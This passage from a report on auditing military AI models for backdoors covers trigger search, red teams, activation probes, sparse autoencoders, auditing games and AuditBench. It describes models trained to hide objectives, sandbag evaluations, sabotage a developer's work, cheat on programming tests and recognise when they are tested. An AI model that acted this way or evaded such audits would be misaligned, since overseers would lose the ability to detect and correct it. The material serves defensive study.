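$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the ministry can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, it would need 3 million such runs.

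A short test proves little, even when the result is impressive. The National Academies describe a contest in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The approximation $3/n$ is too rough for five runs, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the agent's chance of losing a fight. This bound applies only to fights against this pilot in this simulator.

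The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are video frames from 30 flights, the frames from any one flight show much the same vehicles in the same light. In the worst case the 3,000 frames count as only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

The greatest limit is that the bound covers only inputs like those in the test. Suppose a share $q$ of what the system receives in war is of a kind that the testers never tried. Its failure rate in war is then

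$$p_{\text{war}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{tested}} + q\,p_{\text{new}}$$

The test limits $p_{\text{tested}}$ to 0.001 but does not limit $p_{\text{new}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If a fifth of the wartime inputs are new, the highest failure rate consistent with the test is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2, or about 20%. Another million peacetime runs would barely change this number.

A backdoor is the extreme case because its trigger may never occur in peacetime. The true peacetime failure rate can then be zero, so the bound is correct but gives the ministry no protection. The ministry can, however, divide the tests by condition. For instance, 300 runs in smoke without a failure support a failure rate below 1% in smoke, which is a weaker claim than 1 in 1,000 but a more useful one.

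### Searching for a trigger by trial and error

If random tests are unlikely to include the trigger, testers might think of trying every possible one. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its trigger is a sequence of three. The number of sequences is

$$100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$$

At a million tests a second, trying all $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers would take about 32 years. Trying every four-token trigger would take about 3 million years. Even these figures assume that one test is enough to check each sequence and that the testers recognise the planted behaviour when it appears. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable.

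A good guess about the trigger greatly shortens the search. If intelligence suggests that the trigger is three names from a list of 1,000 military units, there are only a billion possible sequences, and the same equipment could try them all in under 17 minutes. Knowing something about the attacker therefore helps the defender far more than buying faster computers. Testers who have the weights can use them to guide the search and avoid most of these trials.

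### Red teams

A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. The National Academies recommend that the Air Force study two situations. In one, the enemy cannot break into the network but uses camouflage and deception to mislead the model or spoil its future training data. In the other, the enemy breaks in first and attacks the model from inside.

The best-known test results for American weapons are in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which examined Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission in nearly all the weapons then under development. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO did not review AI, but an intruder with full control of a system could also replace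 a model's weights file or change a threshold.

Finding a weakness did not ensure that anyone repaired it. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Operators also did not always notice attacks. When one red team rebooted a system, the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed without explanation. An enemy could hide sabotage of an AI system in the same way if its users were accustomed to odd answers.

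GAO examined the subject again in 2021 and found that the Pentagon had improved its cyber tests and guidance, but that three of the five programmes it reviewed had begun with no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. The 2026 report on DOT&E raises the separate question of whether enough independent experts remain to check what the armed services test.

Testing for attacks on the model itself requires specialists. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the SABER programme to build a red team that attacks battlefield AI, including autonomous ground and air vehicles. Researchers had demonstrated most such attacks only in laboratories, so it was unclear how dangerous they were to a working military system. The National Academies had already written that research on standard datasets cannot adequately simulate attacks in operations. They also found that defences built against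 known attacks fail against new ones.

They also judged that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system. That is less reassuring now, because researchers in the 250-document study and later experiments planted backdoors through training data alone. The judgment may still hold for an intruder who wants to read or rewrite the weights, but a red team that attacks only the finished system will miss an important route of attack.

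### Creating wartime conditions on purpose

Directed testing means choosing conditions because they might expose a fault, even if they are rare in peacetime. The Army's endurance test of the Patriot after the Gulf War was one example. A ministry can run its AI system for several weeks without a restart, set its clock forward, send it ten times the usual number of messages and cut off its data sources one at a time.

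Testers should also run the system without its usual network. The National Academies note that many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models assume a constant, fast connection, which forces at the front may not have. A vehicle-recognition model that receives corrected weights every week in peacetime might go months without them in a war. Testers can simulate this by running last year's version on this year's pictures.

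Testing every combination of conditions soon requires too many tests. Ten conditions that can each be on or off, such as smoke, jamming and a missing map, have 1,024 combinations. The Department of Defense manual recommends combinatorial testing, a systematic way to cover interactions between conditions. Six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings, so that any two conditions are tested with both present, with both absent, and with each present without the other. These tests would catch a fault that always appears when smoke and jamming coincide, but might miss one that also requires a missing map.

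Testers can also measure their own defences. The National Academies suggest making a model fail through a simulated backdoor and checking whether the monitoring system detects it. For the vehicle model, the ministry could train a separate copy to mislabel tanks that carry a chosen marking, then install it during an exercise without telling the operators or the people who run the monitors. If nobody notices within a week, a real backdoor could probably go unnoticed for at least that long. After the test, the ministry must remove the copy and confirm that the genuine weights are back in service.

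### Comparison with an independent system

Testers usually need to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one. Differential testing avoids this by giving the same input to two similar systems and treating different outputs as a sign of a fault.

Suppose two vehicle models each label 95% of tanks correctly and call the rest trucks, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of ordinary tanks. If one model has a backdoor that makes it label 95% of tanks with a certain marking as trucks, the two disagree on about 90% of those tanks. Nobody has to know the marking or label the pictures in advance, so the comparison can continue during a war, when the trigger is most likely to appear.

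A single disagreement would mean little, since ordinary errors cause so many. The operators would have to sort the disagreements by place, time and type of vehicle and look for clusters. The second model also has to be independent of the first. If both suppliers fine-tuned the same poisoned base model, or bought pictures from the same contractor, the two models may make the same mistake and agree. When they disagree, a person still has to find out which one is right.

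### Automated auditors

Language models are harder to test this way, because two good answers can be worded quite differently and a problem may appear only after a long conversation. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates much of the testing with other models. A tester writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model favours a foreign government". An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user and any software tools, and adapts the conversation to the tested model's answers. Another model scores the transcript for signs of trouble.

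The ministry could use such a tool to test the system on thousands of invented crises, changing one detail at a time, such as which country would benefit from the advice. But twenty audits without a bad result show only that the failure rate is probably below about 14%, and they are weaker evidence if the auditor keeps writing similar stories.

The auditor also needs some idea of what to look for. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits, including those with Petri, were ineffective when the auditors did not know whom the secretly loyal model served. A ministry can run a separate audit for each state that might want to influence its decisions, but this would miss a loyalty to someone it did not suspect, such as an executive at the supplier.

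### Models that can recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model can distinguish it from real use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this danger to malware that stays inactive while analysts watch it on an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and attacks only when it reaches a real target.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83, which means that given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50, and people scored 0.92. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

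Because a model may be able to recognise a test, testers should make their scenarios hard to distinguish from ordinary work. They can replay recorded messages from real operations and give the model the same software tools and standing instructions as in those operations. A ministry may have to ask for wartime messages from an ally that has fought recently. The ability to recognise a test does not show that a model behaves worse outside it, and a simple backdoor doesn't need this ability.

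## Reading a model's internals for hidden behaviour

Investigators who have a model's weights can record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, as well as test its answers. A planted behaviour may leave signs in these activations.

Reese and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One was clean, and the other two had been poisoned, one with the trigger word "thick" and one with "seriously". They measured attention, the numbers that set how much each word influences the processing of later text. Each poisoned version gave its own trigger more attention than the other two versions did. The test was small, with five prompts for each trigger, and the researchers knew which word to look at. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger needs a sign that doesn't depend on it, such as activity that accompanies deception in general,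 or activity that a clean model would not produce.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose the ministry fears that its language model sometimes leaves facts out of a summary on purpose. Investigators write a few hundred pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for a full summary of a document, and the other tells the model to hide a fact. The investigators run every prompt and record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer, at the last token. They then average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other:

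$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{hide}} - \bar{h}_{\text{full}}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

The result, $w$, is a direction from "full" to "hide". The investigators score a new input by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in $w$ and adding up the products.

With only two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) for hiding and (1, 2) for full summaries, so $w$ is (2, −1). The averages score 5 and 0, so the investigators could set a threshold of 2.5, halfway between those scores. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 1.1) scores 4.5, so they would look into it. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

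Investigators can build this probe without knowing a trigger. If a backdoor makes the model hide facts, and the model's internal activity resembles that in the examples, the probe's score should rise the first time the trigger appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in 2024, using generic pairs of contrasting prompts to predict when the *Sleeper Agents* models would misbehave.

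A deception probe can find hidden behaviour only if that behaviour resembles deception inside the model. A model that labels tanks with a particular marking as trucks has probably learned nothing like deception, so the probe would have nothing to detect.

### Trigger text or planted behaviour?

TrojAI's probe experiment used 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed planted outputs. Reese and colleagues took questions from a public dataset, inserted the trigger at a random place in half of them and cut off the text after it. They cut the other half at random places. For each backdoor, they fitted a probe after every layer. An input counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted output within the next 50 tokens.

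At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because Reese and colleagues picked the best layers using the same data they used to report the scores.

A probe could also score well just by recognising the last word, because every triggered input ended with the trigger. Some probes did well even on the raw input, before the model had processed it. Reese and colleagues repeated the experiment with a false trigger, ending each clean input with the last word of the real trigger phrase. On the raw input, the probes now did no better than guessing. Their scores rose over the next few layers and levelled off after about the fourth of 32, and the best scores were about as high as before. The probes must therefore have used something the model had computed.

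That could still have been the complete trigger phrase, which the false trigger did not contain. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the planted output directly after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later in the text. Perhaps the model's activity shows an output more clearly when the model is about to write it.

However, a probe that recognised only the phrase could also get the lower score. Suppose half the inputs contain the trigger, and the planted output follows in a share $a$ of those. The failures count as negative cases, although they contain the same phrase as the positive ones. A perfect phrase detector would rank every positive case above the clean inputs but could only guess between positive cases and failures:

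$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)}{1 + (1-a)}$$

If the planted output follows 60% of the time, this gives 0.86. On this explanation, backdoors that work more often should be easier to detect. Reese and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction among the backdoors with the later output, so phrase recognition probably doesn't fully explain the result. Fitting the same probe to a clean model would test this more directly, since a clean model can represent the phrase but has no planted behaviour.

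Reese and colleagues fitted every probe to examples containing the real trigger, so the experiment does not show that a probe can find an unknown one. After finding a backdoor, investigators could use such a probe to watch for it in a system that must stay in service. False alarms would then matter a great deal. At Maven's 6 million pages a day, a probe that wrongly flagged one page in 1,000 would produce 6,000 false alarms.

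### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe looks for one thing that investigators have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder gives them a list of things to look at. Single activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated ideas. The autoencoder, a small separate network, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

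$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its fixed direction and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features. People or another model name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. An auditor can then run ordinary prompts through the suspect model and ask why, for example, a feature for a foreign ministry is active during a question about fuel supplies.

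Reese and colleagues tried this on a model with the trigger "playfully" and a clean model with the same design. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers and found readable features for quantities, past times and music. If one of the features belonged to the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but harmless changes to the text, including a false trigger, "talkative", had the same effect, so they could not conclude that they had found a feature for the backdoor. One possible reason is that an autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild its training text, where a rare trigger makes almost no difference.

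### The auditing game of 2025

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a blind test of whether people could find a hidden objective in an AI model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, at the expense of users. They taught it about 52 invented biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, and then trained it to conceal its objective when asked about it. Building the model took several months.

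Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite considerable effort. Marks later said such audits take people "a few days".

One useful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed that objective. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found features connected with the objective that were active even during innocent questions.

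The game's results support giving auditors more access, but we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the data, because the successful teams had both. Only one team had neither. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that other researchers could test their own methods on it.

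### AuditBench

Unlike people, who cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent had uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each of its 14 planted behaviours appears in four models trained in different ways. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

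The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of their results.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
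|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The model has to continue an answer already begun | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports from earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
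| Honesty steering | The tool shifts activations in a direction linked to honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another model that writes many varied inputs for the tool. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than chatting, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

Tools that examined activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. One model was biased against laws regulating AI, and with chat alone the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it found the bias in 8 runs, because the active features pointed to AI regulation and led the agent to ask about it. With another tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, it found the bias in 14. But in a model that cheated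 on programming tests, the autoencoder features pointed to programming contests, and the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did harm because it often made models confess to faults they did not have.

The agent's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. They taught some models the hidden behaviour through documents that described it and others through example conversations, and they used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confession. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker form, but in 22.2% on those trained with conversations and the stronger form. On this harder group, 9 of the 12 extra tools scored below chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

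These rates would be too optimistic for a ministry inspecting a model that may be clean. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would make a convincing but false report of one in a clean model.

### Matching a reference model's activity

Researchers in Bonn proposed another method in 2026, activation-matched fine-tuning. An investigator takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, the training changes the reference model's weights to minimise

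$$\sum_x \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the planted behaviour. The investigator then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger should rank near the top, even if none of them activates the backdoor.

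The researchers tested 12 models with 518 groups of ten prompts each. One model favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a prompt both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Its top-ranked groups included prompts about social policy and others about holding a federal position, so an investigator could have seen both parts of the condition. The rankings for the eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1.0 is perfect, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

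The method did worse on political censorship in two Chinese models. On DeepSeek's model it scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Even a clear difference would not have shown that anyone installed the censorship deliberately, because separately trained models also refuse different requests for innocent reasons.

The method also struggles with an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The two models' activations still differed sharply when such a trigger was present. A ministry could therefore run the reference model beside the working one and look for large differences, though this takes more computing power.

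The researchers also tried to train a backdoor, triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, that would evade their method. The version trained without evasion worked every time, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups. The six evasive versions worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. In the version that worked 13% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place. The researchers see this as evidence that hiding a backdoor from the method weakens the backdoor. However, they tested only one backdoor, and 13% may still be enough for some attackers.

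All 12 models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might reveal less. As with any comparison of two models, the reference model must not come from the same poisoned base model as the suspect one.

### Planted test cases and a real adversary

Two blind games with opposite results show how much detection depends on whether a model conceals its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor examined three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The auditor had about 2,100 automated test conversations to draw on and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated agent alone caught only one saboteur. It had usually recognised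 the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but this evidence was lost in the overall report and the average scores. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores, which a ministry could also do.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models for auditors to examine, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could use prompts and linear probes, but classified only one model correctly. The only model they said they were confident should be deployed was one of the two hiding their ability. The probes had correctly flagged that model, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in others, such as too many double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the warning.

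A foreign intelligence service could be a harder opponent than this red team. Taylor and colleagues did not allow the red team to train its models against probes, although earlier research had shown that such training can work. A state could also spend years studying published detection methods. Narrow fine-tuning, which creates most test cases, changes a small and relatively readable part of a model's activity, according to research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues. A state could avoid it by teaching a behaviour gradually from broad data, which may make the behaviour more diffuse and harder to read.

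In other ways, the red team had an easier task than an enemy would. It controlled the training and could check the finished models before handing them over. Someone who poisons web pages and waits for a developer to collect them controls none of the later training and never sees the ministry's probes. The ministry can keep this advantage by hiding some of its probes and test prompts from suppliers as well as the public.

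### What access to weights and data adds

A ministry may need a model's weights even to use the three best tools in AuditBench, which did not read activations. All three need control over the exact text the model receives, including the marks that separate the user's text from the assistant's, and a supplier's chat service may not allow this. An auditor with the weights always has this control, and can run thousands of attempts without alerting the supplier.

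The weights also allow an auditor to train a copy of the model. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, and after 80 more person-hours with training allowed, they classified two correctly. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct worked example was enough to bring out the full ability of both deceptive models. Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing concealment than at proving that it had existed.

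Training data can help an auditor test a suspicion. If a feature for a certain city is unexpectedly active, the auditor can search the data the contractors delivered for mentions of that city and read them. Without the data, the auditor has to guess which prompts might bring out the connection. Seeing the feature in the first place requires the model's weights, so a ministry that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier's own inspection or send its investigators to work on the supplier's machines.

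## Deciding whether to field a system, and repairing one

A defence ministry can check a model's origin, test its behaviour and examine its activations, and still not know whether the model contains a backdoor. The ministry has to decide whether to field the model anyway, and for that it needs an estimate of how likely a backdoor is and some idea of how much harm a delay would do.

### What a scan result is worth

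Suppose the ministry uses a scanner, a program that examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor. In trials the scanner caught 88% of backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Before the scan, the ministry estimates a 1% chance that its vehicle-labelling model has a backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate $q$ comes from the same formula as the bound on a failure rate after a clean test record:

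$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At that rate, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.88}{0.01 \times 0.88 + 0.99 \times 0.21} \approx 0.04$$

Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor and the scanner would flag 88 of them, but it would also flag about 2,080 clean ones. An alarm therefore justifies investigating the model but not scrapping it. A clean scan lowers the estimated chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.12–0.15%, depending on the true false-alarm rate.

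Testing the scanner on more clean models would help a lot. If it scanned 300 of them without a false alarm, the 3/n rule would put its false alarm rate below about 1%, and a model that set off an alarm would then have at least a 47% chance of being compromised.

The starting figure of 1% is a judgment, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. If intelligence reports suggested that an enemy had reached the supplier's staff, the ministry might start from 10%. A clean scan would then leave about a 1.5% chance of a backdoor, which is higher than the 1% assumed before any scan in the original example.

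The 88% also holds only for backdoors like those in the trials. TrojAI compared detectors in rounds, each with its own set of clean and poisoned models. Reese and colleagues tested the four best detectors from one of the language-model rounds on 12 models with less reliable triggers. All four had previously separated clean from poisoned models perfectly, but the worst now did about as well as guessing. In a question-answering round, the same kind of change did much less harm, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of under 0.05. If an enemy found a type of backdoor that the ministry's scanner caught only 20% of the time, a clean scan would lower the 1% to 0.8% at best.

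### When another check is worth the delay

Let $p$ be the remaining chance of a backdoor, $H$ the harm it would do in a war, and $D$ the cost of waiting for one more check. If that check would catch a share $r$ of the remaining backdoors, waiting makes sense when

$$p\,r\,H > D$$

After a clean scan, with $p$ at 0.15% and $r$ at one half, the harm $H$ would have to be over 1,300 times the harm from the delay to justify waiting. After an alarm, with $p$ at 4%, 50 times would be enough. Nobody can measure $H$ precisely, but using the formula requires officials to state their assumptions. It also shows that waiting achieves nothing unless there is a useful check to run.

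The ministry can also reduce $H$ by limiting what the model may do. A model that sorts maintenance reports can do less damage than the same model choosing targets. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which uses monitoring to block harmful actions while the model is in use, on the assumption that nobody may ever be certain the model is sound. They present it as a complement to secure infrastructure, data audits and model audits.

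### Checks that fail for different reasons

Running the same scanner twice adds little, because it will probably miss the same backdoor again. If a second scanner also catches 88% of backdoors, and its misses are independent of the first scanner's, the two together would miss only 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%. Two clean scans would then lower the ministry's 1% to about 0.02%. In practice, a weak trigger may escape both scanners, so the true figure would be higher.

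The ministry also has to decide what to do when the scanners disagree. If each scanner's false-positive rate is at the 21% upper limit, investigating every model that either one flags would mean investigating 38% of clean models. Investigating only models that both flag would cut that to 4%, but would catch only 77% of backdoors.

TrojAI provides evidence that using a variety of detectors helps. Reese and colleagues combined detectors from different research teams by training a set of decision trees on the detectors' outputs, then tested the combination on models the teams had never seen. They scored it by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.69.

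| Detectors | Image round | Text-sentiment round |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from all teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |

In the image round, the combined detectors gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86%, compared with 79% for the best team alone. Five detectors did almost as well as all 17, so the other 12 were mostly redundant.

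Other ways of combining detectors did worse. In a second TrojAI study, two simpler statistical methods often did well on familiar models but lost much of their advantage on new ones. In the question-answering round, one scored 0.701 on new models (lower is better), slightly worse than answering "50%" every time, while the best single detector scored 0.399. Many of the detectors were strongly correlated, so combining them may have repeated their shared errors.

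A ministry would probably do better to combine a scanner, a check of the supplier's records and a comparison with an independent model than to use three scanners. A backdoor that passes the records check may still show up in the scan or the comparison.

### Ways to repair a model

If the ministry finds a backdoor, it has several possible repairs.

| Repair | What engineers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
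| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on checked examples | May leave the response to the trigger intact |
| Pruning | Remove parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor | Can remove useful abilities |
| Distillation | Train a second model to imitate the first on clean inputs | The copy may inherit the flaw |
| Input filtering | Reject or alter inputs that may contain a trigger | Misses triggers that look ordinary |
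| Return to an earlier version | Reinstall weights saved before the tampering | Somebody has to know when it happened |
| Retraining | Train again from checked data | Slow, and the new data may also contain poison |

Fine-tuning alone is a weak remedy, since some backdoors have survived safety training. One TrojAI team tried a more drastic version called selective amnesia. The team first trained the model on clean pictures with random labels, which erased both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. It then retrained the model on that task with a small set of correctly labeled pictures. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

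Another team used a simple input filter that blurred images before they reached the model, because many triggers are fine, sharp patterns. Blurring might remove a small sticker from a picture of a tank, but it would not stop a backdoor that responds to the tank's ordinary camouflage.

Returning to an earlier version is quick, which makes it attractive in a war. If the training log shows that a contractor delivered poisoned pictures in March, the February weights were not trained on them. Those weights may still contain older flaws, and they lack later improvements. Retraining can remove more flaws, but the National Academies warn that an adversary can poison the data used to update a model after deployment. An enemy who knows that the ministry retrains on drone video can do this by staging scenes for the drones to film.

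### What repairs left behind in TrojAI

TrojAI's organisers scored repairs with a measure they called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cut the vehicle model's attack success from 95% to 19% and its accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity would be 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. For a model that was already clean, only the accuracy term counts.

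Reese and colleagues report these results for image classifiers after repair:

| Repair | Attack success remaining | Accuracy of poisoned models | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Simple pruning badly damaged clean models. In the scanner example, about 96 of every 100 flagged models could be clean, so a ministry that pruned every flagged model could ruin far more models than it repaired.

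The best method used a separate network to correct a model's activations on each new image after comparing them with its activations on 300 reference images. Its developers trained that network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned. A ministry would need a similar collection of the kind of model it uses, with known backdoors. In a related test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source.

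Even a 7% success rate may be too high. If an enemy can try a trigger 50 times and each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.93^{50}$, or about 97%.

Repairs to language models did much worse. The entry with the best fidelity left an attack success rate of 66%, and its repaired models scored 58% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The organisers' sample program left a rate of 76%, and its repaired models scored 59%. The repair that left the lowest attack success rate, 41%, destroyed most of the models' usefulness. They scored only 25% on MMLU, about what guessing gives with four options per question.

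Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. TrojAI's organisers could measure what remained because they had planted the triggers themselves. A ministry that has found one trigger can check whether it still works after a repair, but the model may have another. Some researchers are developing repairs with mathematical guarantees, such as adding random noise during training, but the guarantees cover only the kinds of trigger their assumptions allow.

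### Work the model has already done

Replacing a bad model does not fix what it has already produced. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a coding model plants flaws in American software, and the developer finds the tampering nine months after release. By then nobody can separate the safe code from the flawed code, and companies and agencies have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

Good records would reduce the scale of such a recovery. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Pentagon software teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. They must treat AI-written code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must also approve AI changes to functions that affect security or safety. If a model later proves faulty,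 investigators can use the records to start with the programs it helped to write. The ministry should keep the same kind of record for intelligence summaries and target lists.

### Testing again after a change

A system's approval should cover one combination of weights, software, data sources and hardware. When any of them changes, the ministry has to repeat at least some of its tests.

| Change | Possible new fault | What to repeat |
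|---|---|---|
| New or repaired weights | New errors or a new backdoor | Record checks, scans and the full set of behaviour tests |
| New sensor or sensor software | Images that differ from the training data | Tests with known objects in front of the new sensor |
| New source of reports | False reports, copied reports or hidden instructions | Tests with planted false reports and instructions |
| Different chips or compressed weights | Rounding errors, compiler bugs or missing memory protection | The same inputs on the old and new systems, plus a security check |

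An average score can hide the harm an update does. Suppose the new model for identifying vehicles corrects 150 of the old one's mistakes on 10,000 pictures but makes 120 new ones. Its accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.3%. If 90 of the new mistakes involve the same type of tank, a commander facing that tank would be better off with the old version. Testers should therefore examine every picture on which the two versions give different answers.

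Some changes are unplanned. The National Academies give the examples of dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes slowly changing in satellite images. The ministry therefore needs to test the system on a regular schedule as well as after each update.

### If a fault appears in war

When a system develops a fault, commanders need a fallback that works within minutes, long before anyone knows the cause. They might switch off one function, such as target ranking, and keep the map and messaging running. They might also return to the last approved version, switch to another supplier's model, or work by hand.

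Without its AI, the 20-person team in the Army demonstration could not do the work of 2,000 people by hand. At the pace Pentagon officials reported for the Iran war, Maven helped strike about 340 targets a day. At a hundredth of that pace, the ratio of 20 people to 2,000, a staff would handle three or four. This comparison is rough, but it shows that a manual fallback needs a list, written in peacetime, of the few tasks that must continue.

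The instructions should be specific. The Army's warning to Patriot crews in 1991 was too vague to act on, but they could have followed an order to restart the system every eight hours. For an AI system, the order might be to stop using its target labels if it misses more than two of 20 known vehicles in the hourly check. The order should also name the officer who can make that decision without asking headquarters, and require technicians to copy the machine's memory before they restart it.

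If commanders would shut down a system at the first rumour of a backdoor, an enemy could disable it by spreading a rumour, which would be easier than planting a backdoor. The ministry can reduce this danger by allowing a full shutdown only after the system fails a check, while letting any commander demand human confirmation of the system's outputs in the meantime.

### Who may approve fielding

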